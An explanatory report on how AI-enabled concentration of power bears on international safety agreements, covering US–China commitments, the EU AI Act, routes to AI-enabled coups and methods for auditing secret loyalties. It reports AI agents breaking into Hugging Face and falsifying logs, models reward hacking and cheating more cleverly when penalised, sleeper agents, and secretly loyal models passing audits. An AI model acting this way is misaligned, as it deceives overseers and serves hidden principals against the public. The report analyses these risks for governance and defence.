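# How concentration of power through advanced AI affects international safety agreements

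## What concentration of power means, and which international commitments exist

Concentration of power through advanced artificial intelligence is the prospect that a small group of people, in a company or a government, could use AI systems to gain a degree of control that today requires the cooperation of many others. An international AI safety agreement is a commitment between states, binding or not, to limit or oversee the dangerous development or use of AI. Any agreement between states assumes that each government can speak for its country, can make its companies comply, and stands to lose something if it cheats. If a small group gained control of a leading AI project, all three assumptions might fail at once.

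Most of the concern is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the projects that build them. Developers train and run these systems on specialised chips. The chips and the processing they do are both usually called "compute". Several developers say they are working towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. But the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for AI in general, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), so an American text about SI from 2026 may concern ordinary systems.

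### Power, and when its concentration is extreme

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others", a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. The words about resistance matter most. A firm that can switch off a government's payment system until the government drops a bill has power in Weber's sense because it gets its way despite the government's opposition, whereas a firm whose customers like its product has influence.

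On their account, concentration becomes extreme when AI has let one actor or a small group acquire power, the group has used it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order is so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They put no number on "small group". Anyone drafting an agreement needs one to settle which cases count, and fewer than 25 people is a workable threshold, roughly the size of a cabinet or of a company's board and top executives combined. Power is then extremely concentrated when fewer than 25 people decide the main political and economic outcomes and nobody else can check them. The number is a convention and matters less than the absence of checks, so a cabinet of twenty that a parliament can dismiss would not qualify. A group of forty whom no one can dismiss would be nearly as bad as a group of twenty, despite exceeding the threshold.

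The world is some way from this. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%.

Market concentration is different from concentration of power, though the two are often mentioned together. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. That is a near-monopoly, yet Nvidia still needs a US government licence to sell its second-tier H200 chip to China. A company can dominate a market and remain entirely subject to law. Market share matters here because it could give a company power over governments, but showing that it has done so requires separate evidence.

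Concentration of power is also different from AI systems escaping human control. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that during a test in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. That was a loss of control. If an executive had ordered the break-in and the agents had obeyed, the AI would have been fully under control and the problem would have been the executive. Research that makes AI systems reliably obedient reduces the danger of escape, but by itself it does nothing about who gives the orders, and it may even make that problem worse. 80,000 Hours argues that some of the dynamics that would let a misaligned system seize power would also help the humans who control an AI system to do so. The two dangers can be hard to tell apart from outside, especially when someone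 has given a system a secret loyalty, which is a deliberate and undisclosed disposition to advance one actor's interests.

### Why control of AI could become control of a country

Rulers depend on other people. Stead and Hobbs write that every head of state has needed a ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might mount a challenge. Company heads depend on boards and senior executives. Both also need many people to do the work. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Citing these figures, 80,000 Hours argues that large undertakings have always required persuading many people that they are at least acceptable.

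An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of the human supporters it would otherwise need. For example, a president who loses a vote and orders the army to close the parliament depends on many people. Officers have to pass the order on, soldiers have to carry it out, prosecutors have to find charges, clerks have to keep paying the troops, and engineers have to cut some telephone lines and keep others open. Each of them can refuse, resign, leak the plan or work slowly, and if enough do, the order fails. If AI systems that follow instructions replaced most of these people, the president would need only the few who can instruct the systems. A small group could gain control of such systems in several ways, including through an official chain of command.

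AI could also concentrate power by means other than force. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented people work productively, pay taxes and seldom rebel. If a few AI companies came to supply most public revenue, that reason would weaken even if elections continued. 80,000 Hours adds that people may lose the ability to see what is going on, because the same few actors would own the systems that inform and advise them. It also describes a feedback loop in which a project whose AI can do AI research might improve its systems much faster than its competitors. Carried far enough, this would give the project a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that others could no longer stop or punish it.

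The argument that advanced AI could concentrate power depends on three conditions, and nobody has yet observed the final outcome. AI has to become good enough to do the work of soldiers and officials as well as programmers, institutions have to hand over that work without keeping a human veto, and control over the systems has to stay with a few people. The last condition is the most doubtful. 80,000 Hours itself lists ways it could fail: the feedback loop might stall, laggards might catch up, and strong commercial competition might give everyone equally capable models. It also notes that mature democracies have almost never suffered coups, and that a group that seized one government would still be far from making all the important decisions in the world. It cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but the same chance of automating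 all human occupations only by 2116. Such different answers in one survey suggest that the dates deserve little trust. The exact date matters less for international agreements than it might seem, because treaties commonly outlive the governments that sign them.

### Who holds the compute

Frontier AI is much more concentrated than income. On a generous count, about ten companies train models at or near the frontier. Five are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), and a similar number are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. According to figures collected by Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

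Shares by country are harder to find. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 large computing clusters and placed about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China as of spring 2025. These proportions are rough, because the data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and builders have added a great deal since. They are consistent with the company figures, in which the three largest holders are all American. The paper also found that private companies' share of the performance had doubled, from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A government that signs an agreement about frontier AI is therefore mostly making promises about how private companies will use their own computers.

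American policy is pushing the distribution further in the same direction. AsiaOne reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, an interested party, said China's own chipmaking was "probably many years behind". Four days later Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he holds to that, more of the world's compute will be under one government's jurisdiction, which makes it easier to inspect and also easier for that government to seize.

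### The parts of a safety agreement

Any safety agreement has to settle who joins, what it limits, who checks and what follows a breach.

The parties to international safety agreements are usually states. Because companies hold the models, a state can promise only what it can enforce at home. An agreement can limit the compute used to train a model, the model's abilities, its release, or particular uses such as launching weapons. A limit on use still allows development, and a party that keeps developing can abandon the limit at short notice. Verification is how parties check that others are complying, through methods ranging from declarations and inspections to chip monitoring. A breach may lead to fines, trade restrictions, the other side's withdrawal, or only embarrassment.

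An agreement that allowed only two or three licensed frontier AI projects would be far easier to verify than one that allowed fifty. But it would also put the people in charge of those projects in the position that makes extreme concentration of power possible.

### What exists in early December 2026

| Commitment | Who has joined | Legally binding | Who checks | Limit on frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
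| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | United States, China | No | Nobody | None |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions (November 2026) | United States, China | No, and no joint text | Nobody | None; concerns use |
| AI summit declarations (since 2023) | Dozens of states | No | Nobody | None |
| Seoul company commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies at signing | No | The companies themselves | Conditional, at thresholds each company sets |
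| Declaration on human control at the UN (September 2026) | 22 countries | No | No known arrangement | None known |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (open since September 2024) | States that ratify it | Yes | Parties report to one another | None |
| EU AI Act | The 27 EU members | Yes | European Commission, for frontier models | Conditions on sale, no ceiling |

The arrangement between the United States and China matters most, because those two countries hold nearly all the frontier projects. It began as an addition to trade talks. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired a first AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026, during what China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as consultations on economic and trade issues. Days later, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, each government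 published its own account. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the wording of both accounts, which closely match in describing a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. But the White House wrote "SI" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange "by" November where Beijing promised it "in" November. Neither difference does much harm, but two governments that cannot agree on a name for the technology will find it harder to agree on which systems a limit covers.

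The channel is the more concrete half. Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) summarises a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said the two sides were still creating this direct line, which would let each quickly notify the other of serious incidents with its own models. It would help if, for example, AI agents from one country got into the other's power grid and the first government needed to show that it had not ordered an attack.

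However, nobody has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed this out the morning after the announcement. Before the November meeting, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* still quoted an investor asking whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA what would have to come first: laws in both countries that oblige AI companies to report serious incidents, then a common threshold for passing a report on, then technical staff to handle it. Without the domestic laws, each government knows only what its companies choose to tell it, and a company whose leaders were misusing its systems would be the least likely to report it.

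The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's account, relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. AsiaOne quotes Bessent applying the rule to "any military decisions" in one sentence and only to the launch of a "major military operation" in another. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes in its headline that neither side has explained how the rule would work in practice.

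If both governments followed the rule exactly, it would guard against a machine starting a war, but not against a leader who commands an automated army alone, because that leader's involvement would satisfy the rule. A rule to limit concentration of power would have to require the involvement of several people who answer to different institutions, any of whom could refuse.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ calls this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win, and reports that he gave no details about content or timing. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in Shenzhen, only a pledge of greater cooperation on AI in the Chinese account. It also reports that Trump assured Xi that no problem would arise between them "as long as you and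 I are in charge". As Trump describes it, the understanding depends on the two leaders themselves, and he has two years left in office.

UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed the dialogue's promised second round for 27 November. Neither government is known to have published a result, so it is safest to treat the round as scheduled, with its outcome unknown. Expectations were low. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

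The wider summits have included more countries but agreed on less. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In Paris, in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit declaration. The commitment closest to a limit on development came from companies. In Seoul, sixteen of them promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. Each company sets its own threshold, can change it, and judges for itself whether it has crossed it.

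AI dominated the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts the events from the viewpoint of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Aguirre heads. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence but has no power to inspect anyone, warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

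In Venice in September 2024, a group of scientists from China and Western countries, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, called for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that states adopted minimum measures such as registering models. A year later, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left before that deadline, governments had no such agreement. Aguirre instead proposes measures that each country could take by itself, including licensing before development and excluding companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. Exclusion has the advantage of not needing consent from the country where the company is based.

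The European Union's AI Act already applies that principle. It is binding law and covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other commitment in the table gives an outside body comparable powers over a frontier developer.

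Two of the Act's exclusions matter for concentration of power. It does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it largely excludes research and development done before a model is put on the market. If a company trained a very capable model, kept it for its own use or its government's, and never offered it to European customers, the Commission would have little to inspect and no model to withdraw from the market.

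## How to identify who could take control, and by what route

If a company or a government keeps its most capable model to itself, few of today's rules apply to it. Whether it could use that model to take control of a country depends on how many people's help it would still need and who could still stop it.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI on society, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. In it, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine who could use advanced AI to take control, and how. They consider AI that can control robots and outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack. No system available when they wrote came close. They estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run one to ten billion copies of such a system, if it computed as efficiently as a human brain. Each copy would work about five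 times as many hours as a person. Even if the low end of this estimate were a hundred times too high, the company would have the equivalent of 50 million workers, many times more than any employer has today.

### The checks that AI could remove

The report identifies three risk factors, each of which removes a different check on a leader.

| Risk factor | Check that disappears | What has to happen first |
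|---|---|---|
| An AI workforce loyal to one leader | Subordinates who can refuse, resign or leak | An institution replaces its staff with AI that puts the leader's orders first |
| Secret loyalties | Overseers who would reject a disloyal system | Someone hides the loyalty in training, and an important institution then uses the system |
| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Rivals with comparable abilities | One project gets far ahead, or a few insiders keep the best models to themselves |

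A loyal AI workforce can come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. The robots follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict. In another, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that obeys any legal instruction. Some engineers want wider ethical limits, but the managers reject this because such limits would harm productivity. If no law forbids putting a secret loyalty into the next model, the system will do so when told to. The leaders in both scenarios may want only speed and control. An assessor therefore learns more from how the systems rank conflicting orders than from guesses about what a leader intends.

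One objection is that institutions adopt new technology slowly. Even when AI can do a civil servant's job, a government must buy it, test it and change the rules that require a human signature before using it for that job. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them, and a 50% chance that less than ten years will. The personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them.

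A ten-year gap would give legislatures time to write rules and leave in place many officials who could refuse an order. But these figures describe the whole economy, and a coup needs only a few institutions. According to Forethought, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when their leaders could keep other forces from intervening. Competition is also likely to push armies and AI companies to automate early. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace most of a government, but it offers much less protection against a few people with exclusive access to advanced AI, because they don't need anyone outside their project to adopt it.

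A secret loyalty could defeat even careful oversight. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of its engineers with obedient AI. The head could order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would build it into the one after that, and no other human would know. The company could eventually sell a model with this loyalty to the army. Hadshar said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the person behind the loyalty might never need to seize a radio station, because the systems could ignore certain orders and follow others.

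Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, so the basic idea works on a small scale. These demonstrations don't show that a hidden loyalty would survive several generations of models, and much depends on whether auditors could find it. The plan also fails if the army buys its AI elsewhere, so it is most plausible for a company far ahead of its competitors.

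People with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to develop weapons without human staff who might alert the press, hack into the army's drones, or search a constitution for weak points. Forethought expects access to narrow as development costs rise, especially if governments merge projects or if one company's AI begins to speed up its own research. Executives could also restrict the best model to themselves for security reasons, which might be valid at the time. Forethought considers the danger greatest with a single leading project, but still serious with several equally capable ones.

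So far, however, AI has spread widely. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* describes a fast-growing and largely uncontrolled mass of models and agents behind the frontier. These include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If rivals are only months behind, perhaps nobody could keep an advantage long enough to use it.

How long a lead needs to be depends on how much the AI can do in that time. Forethought suggests that an AI system could do a month's thinking, or even a year's, in a single day. At those speeds, a three-month lead would allow for seven to ninety years of thinking. Experiments and construction, such as building a drone factory, would still take time, so the advantage would probably be greatest in hacking and political strategy, where there is little to build.

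A rival also needs compute. If two organisations have the same model and one has a hundred times as many chips, it can run roughly a hundred times as many copies. Open-weight models make it hard for one company to monopolise an ability, but they do little to stop one company from running far more copies than its rivals. Hadshar expects significant gaps between developers even without runaway self-improvement, partly because richer actors can buy more compute and convert it directly into AI labour.

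Theft could also close the gap. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks that if a company delayed releasing very powerful systems for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the systems, or the techniques for building them, would leak or be stolen. He said this in an interview that the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The thief might well be a foreign government. A second state would then have the technology, but the public in either country would have no more control over it than before.

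The risk factors are more dangerous in combination. A company head with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to design systems that are secretly loyal to them, and government auditors with weaker AI might not detect the loyalty. If obedient AI had already replaced the engineers, none would be left to report it. A head of state could ask the strongest model how to get loyal AI systems into the army with the least resistance. An assessor who checks each factor separately might judge all of them tolerable and miss the danger.

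### Which routes look most likely

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Routes that involve a head of government account for most of the estimated risk. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total.

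One of the two main routes is for an autocracy to overtake the democracies in AI. Its rulers already hold power at home, so they would not need a coup. AI would free them from relying on generals and officials, and a large enough lead would let them dictate terms to other countries. Getting ahead would be the main difficulty, because American companies have far more compute and the United States restricts China's access to chips. But an autocracy could steal the leading model, or catch up if the democracies slowed down and it did not. An agreement that restrained only the democracies would therefore make this route more likely.

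A democratic head of government could also take control by teaming up with a leading AI company. A president commands the army and appoints prosecutors but has no frontier AI, while the company has the AI but no troops or legal authority. Normally each can restrain the other, since the government can raid a company that overreaches and the company can refuse to build what an overreaching president asks for. If the two cooperate, both checks disappear.

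Anyone trying to take control would still have to overcome the courts, the legislature, the next election, rival companies and their own staff. How much these obstacles matter depends partly on how many people in those institutions AI has already replaced. In Hadshar's example, a head of state has government and military AI systems trained to be personally loyal, and can then cancel an election.

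nonplus gives companies acting alone a lower probability mainly because a company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. This is a strong argument. A data centre is a large building with a power line, and police can enter it.

To stop a company from taking control, a government has to notice in time, which may be hard if its analysts rely on the company's models. It also has to want to act, and ministers may hesitate if they need the company's tax payments or its lead over a foreign rival. Even if they do act, one obvious way to stop the company is to take over its systems, which gives the power to whoever runs the government. So governments' ability to stop companies reduces the risk from companies more than it reduces the total risk.

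Each of these routes has a domestic part and an international part. Forethought argues that if one country gained a decisive advantage, whoever seized its government might effectively control the world. If several countries stayed close in capability, a coup in one of them would be a disaster for its citizens, but other governments could still resist or bargain with the new regime.

That less extreme case is at least as important for the design of a safety agreement. The country would still exist and could still sign treaties, but a handful of people would decide whether it kept them. The 23% estimate is only for control of humanity's future. The chance that an agreement would have to deal with such a country could be higher.

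### How much weight the 23% can bear

nonplus says that the ranges are wide, and that the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts helps readers find where they disagree with it, but the result is still one person's judgement. To take an invented example, suppose a route needs four things to happen in turn. Someone who gives each of them a 50% chance will get about 6% for the whole route, and someone who gives each a 70% chance will get 24%. For events that have never happened, there is little evidence with which to choose between 50% and 70%.

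Other estimates differ widely. The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the probability that the current path leads by default to stable autocracy above 50%, and uses a simulation to argue that the chance to intervene ends around 2027. Its author expects it to be wrong in specific ways. Stable autocracy is also a broader outcome than control by fewer than 25 people, so the estimates for the two do not contradict each other, but neither confirms the other.

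There is also less independent agreement than the number of publications suggests. Hadshar co-wrote the report on coups, wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of the problem and gave the interview about it. Forethought, where she works, published nonplus's estimates. These sources develop the argument in unusual detail, but their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, criticises seemingly precise probabilities of AI catastrophe in general. Its two writers say they have no special expertise in AI, but they have spent years examining predictions of environmental disaster. They argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and they want analysts to examine the pathways and the assumptions behind the numbers. nonplus's post does set out pathways, and its ranking of them is more useful than its total of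 23%. A reader can accept that a president allied with an AI company is more dangerous than a company alone without accepting that total.

The estimate also depends heavily on its assumptions. Many people who follow AI would accept that superintelligence could arrive this century. *My AI Opinions* gives a 75% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2045, although superintelligence would have to be more capable than that. According to his interviewer's summary, Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

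The assumption that AI will do what its controllers intend is much more doubtful. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes produces models that cheat more cleverly. He thinks the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted almost as they would have in an attempted takeover. A Breakthrough Journal article finds little evidence in that incident that the agents acted of their own volition. If Christiano's estimate were right and AI obeyed its controllers in only half of possible futures, the 23% would apply only to that half and would add about 12 percentage points to the overall risk.

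Coups could happen in the other half too. A leader might seize power with AI that only appeared loyal, rule for a while, and then lose control to it. Forethought regards this as a real possibility, and notes that only obvious disobedience by the AI would make leaders less likely to try. The country's citizens and treaty partners would already have faced a coup by the time the AI turned on its leader.

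*New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about the 80,000 Hours article, mentions a related complaint from critics that most takeovers would mix human and AI power-seeking, and that most of the future's value would be lost whichever side won. The claim about lost value may be true in the long run, but negotiators need to know who is in charge, because threats and offers sometimes work on a human usurper, while nobody knows what would work on a hostile AI.

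Even reliably obedient AI could end up making most of the decisions. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that by early December 2026 many people had recognised strong pressures to hand control to a superintelligence, even one that does what people want. A ruler whose AI advisers were nearly always right would have little reason to overrule them, and after some years might no longer understand the questions well enough to do so.

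Davidson and his co-authors think that countermeasures could reduce the risk of AI-enabled coups to very low levels if work on them starts early. One reason they give is that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity.

### Concentration that nobody plans

Most people could also lose power without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests fairly well because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on people for work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A business that ignored human needs would soon run out of staff and customers.

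AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A firm that kept people in every important decision might lose to a competitor that did not. As firms replaced workers, wages would fall, and people with less to spend would matter less as customers. Workers who expected this would invest less in training, which would make AI still more attractive to employers. The firms that gained would use some of their money to influence policy and public opinion in favour of further automation. Each of these decisions could be a reasonable response to competition, and all of this could happen without a conspiracy or a sudden jump in AI capability.

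Some historical evidence supports the idea that governments look after citizens because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states expanded public education and political rights partly to get skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. This makes it difficult for an international agreement to address, because there is nobody to deter and no single event to call a breach. It could also be hard to detect. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which the economy booms and people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing, so an assessor who looked only at living standards would miss the problem.

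It is unclear whether a small group would end up in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think that much of the power could pass to AI systems, because they would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. Hadshar describes a future between this and a coup, in which elections continue but biased AI systems run by large technology companies help parties choose their candidates. Since nobody has a job, the candidates compete over which handouts to offer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. She worries most that new wealth, public confusion about what is happening and deliberate power grabs could reinforce one another.

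Unplanned concentration would also make a deliberate seizure easier. If a ministry replaces nine-tenths of its staff with AI to save money, a later president who wants to misuse the ministry has far fewer people to persuade.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. The changes these scenarios describe might well interrupt it, since unemployed people can still vote, protest and block data centres. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that people may fail to coordinate because companies would be using their growing wealth to shape politics and opinion at the same time.

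Norway is a partial counterexample to the claim about states. It receives a large share of its public revenue from oil and gas and has remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's need for income tax. But Norwegians still staff its ministries and army, so the comparison covers only part of the argument. How fast human influence would decline, and whether people could reverse the decline, is very uncertain. Hadshar says that if AI stayed at its current level, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not much about the extreme kind.

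### What to ask about a company or a state

An assessor can find out much of what a leader would be able to do, but cannot know what the leader will want in five years. Bad answers to several questions about those abilities should cause more concern than one very bad answer.

- How many people would have to cooperate for the leader to misuse the most capable AI, and could any of them refuse? If a chief executive and two engineers are enough, it makes no difference that the company employs thousands.
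- Which do the AI systems follow when the law and the leader conflict? An unclear rule is a bad sign, especially in military systems.
- Who can use the strongest model before its release or without its safeguards, and does anyone outside that group see a record of what they do with it?
- How far behind is the nearest rival, both in months and in compute? A rival under the same government may offer little protection if that government is the problem.
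- What work have the army, police, courts and civil service already handed to AI, and could people take it back within a few weeks?
- How many unrelated companies supply the AI that the government and army use?
- Who could legally stop the company or the head of government? Could they find out what was happening without relying on that party's own AI, and would they lose anything by acting?
- How closely does the head of government work with one particular AI company, and what could the two do together that neither could do alone?
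- How much of the state's revenue comes from AI companies, and how much still comes from people's work?
- What evidence does the leader have that the AI would obey during a seizure of power? Good evidence that it might not obey could make even an ambitious leader hesitate.

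## How to find concealed interests in AI systems and the bodies that run them

Asking who can instruct an AI system, and whose orders it puts first, is useful only if the answers are true. The system may have a secret loyalty, and the people who run or inspect it may have undisclosed interests or plans. For example, an inspector may own shares in the company she inspects, or an executive may intend to reserve the next model for himself and a few allies.

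Searching an AI system for a secret loyalty is largely a technical job, because the cause must lie in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or in its operator's instructions. A person's secret plan may exist only in their head, and it leaves evidence when they start to pay, recruit or instruct others. If plotters used AI instead of human helpers, their instructions to AI systems would become more important as evidence.

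### Narrow and broad loyalties

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call the person or body that benefits from a secret loyalty the principal, which could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful actor. They distinguish secret loyalties from overt ones. If a company stated in its published specification that its model should favour the company's products, customers could buy elsewhere and regulators could object. These pressures do little against a loyalty designed to escape notice.

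Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places secret loyalties on two dimensions. The first is the range of situations in which the loyalty is active. At the narrow end, an assistant that helps a ministry choose suppliers might behave normally unless one particular firm has made a bid. At the broad end, it would consider in every task whether the principal it secretly serves had something to gain. The second dimension is how freely the system chooses its actions. A narrow system always does one fixed thing, such as ranking the favoured firm first, while a broad one uses its own judgement and might leave an awkward fact out of a briefing or suggest wording for a regulation that favours its principal.

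An auditor may never test the situation that activates a narrow loyalty. A broad loyalty affects far more of the system's behaviour, but each act may look like an ordinary judgement a person could have made. Published experiments have so far produced only narrow loyalties, and nobody has shown that current methods could produce a reliable broad one. The coup scenarios that most worry Forethought require a loyalty that is broad or nearly so. Still, small demonstration models with secret loyalties have already passed some outside audits.

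The best-known case in a commercial product is ambiguous. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. According to the company, the model's reasoning was that it had no opinions as an AI but was built by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then changed the model's instructions.

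The explanation is plausible, since a model can learn from public text who owns it and infer that the owner's views matter. If it is right, Grok 4 did not have a secret loyalty in Kwon and colleagues' sense, because nobody had deliberately put one there. But outsiders could not confirm the explanation without seeing how xAI had trained and instructed the model. They noticed the behaviour only because Grok displayed its searches. If the interface had hidden them, users would have received the same answers with no sign of where they came from.

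### What helps the people who search

A secret loyalty in an AI system is easier to look for than bad behaviour in general, which could come from any goal the system picked up in training. The loyalty has to be to somebody, and Kwon and colleagues regard this as the defenders' main advantage. Fairly few people have both a motive and the means to create one: senior officials in a few governments, the heads of AI companies, and staff who can alter the training. Auditors can give a system the same task repeatedly and change only the name. If it finds signs of fraud in a file about a mayor but overlooks them when the same file names its developer's chief executive, the auditors have a reason to investigate.

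Such tests have to be realistic, because models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. Auditors can also look inside the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models that had received extra training on a narrow subject. They could identify the subject with simple tools by comparing a model's internal activity before and after that training. An auditor could therefore learn something about a hidden change without having to guess what triggers it. However, the method requires a copy of the model from before the change, and someone who controlled the whole training process might leave fainter traces than these experiments did.

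Different companies' models are unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so a government could give the same question to models from three suppliers and investigate any suspicious disagreement. This requires several suppliers of similar ability, and it fails if one actor, most likely a national government, can pressure all of them.

### Who has a reason to look

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the bodies best placed to search for concealed loyalties may not want to find all of them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Agency and other agencies' testing teams have good reason to look for a model that favours its developer or a foreign state. But because they all belong to the executive branch, they have little reason to look for one that favours the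 president or their own senior officials. The commentary adds that their evaluations are classified and that no independent third party audits the models for such biases.

The executive could also put pressure on developers. It controls export licences for chips, enforces antitrust law and decides which products agencies may buy. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. A company under this pressure may adjust its model to suit officials without being asked. When a government gets access to a model to check it for hidden loyalties, it also gets a chance to influence how the model behaves.

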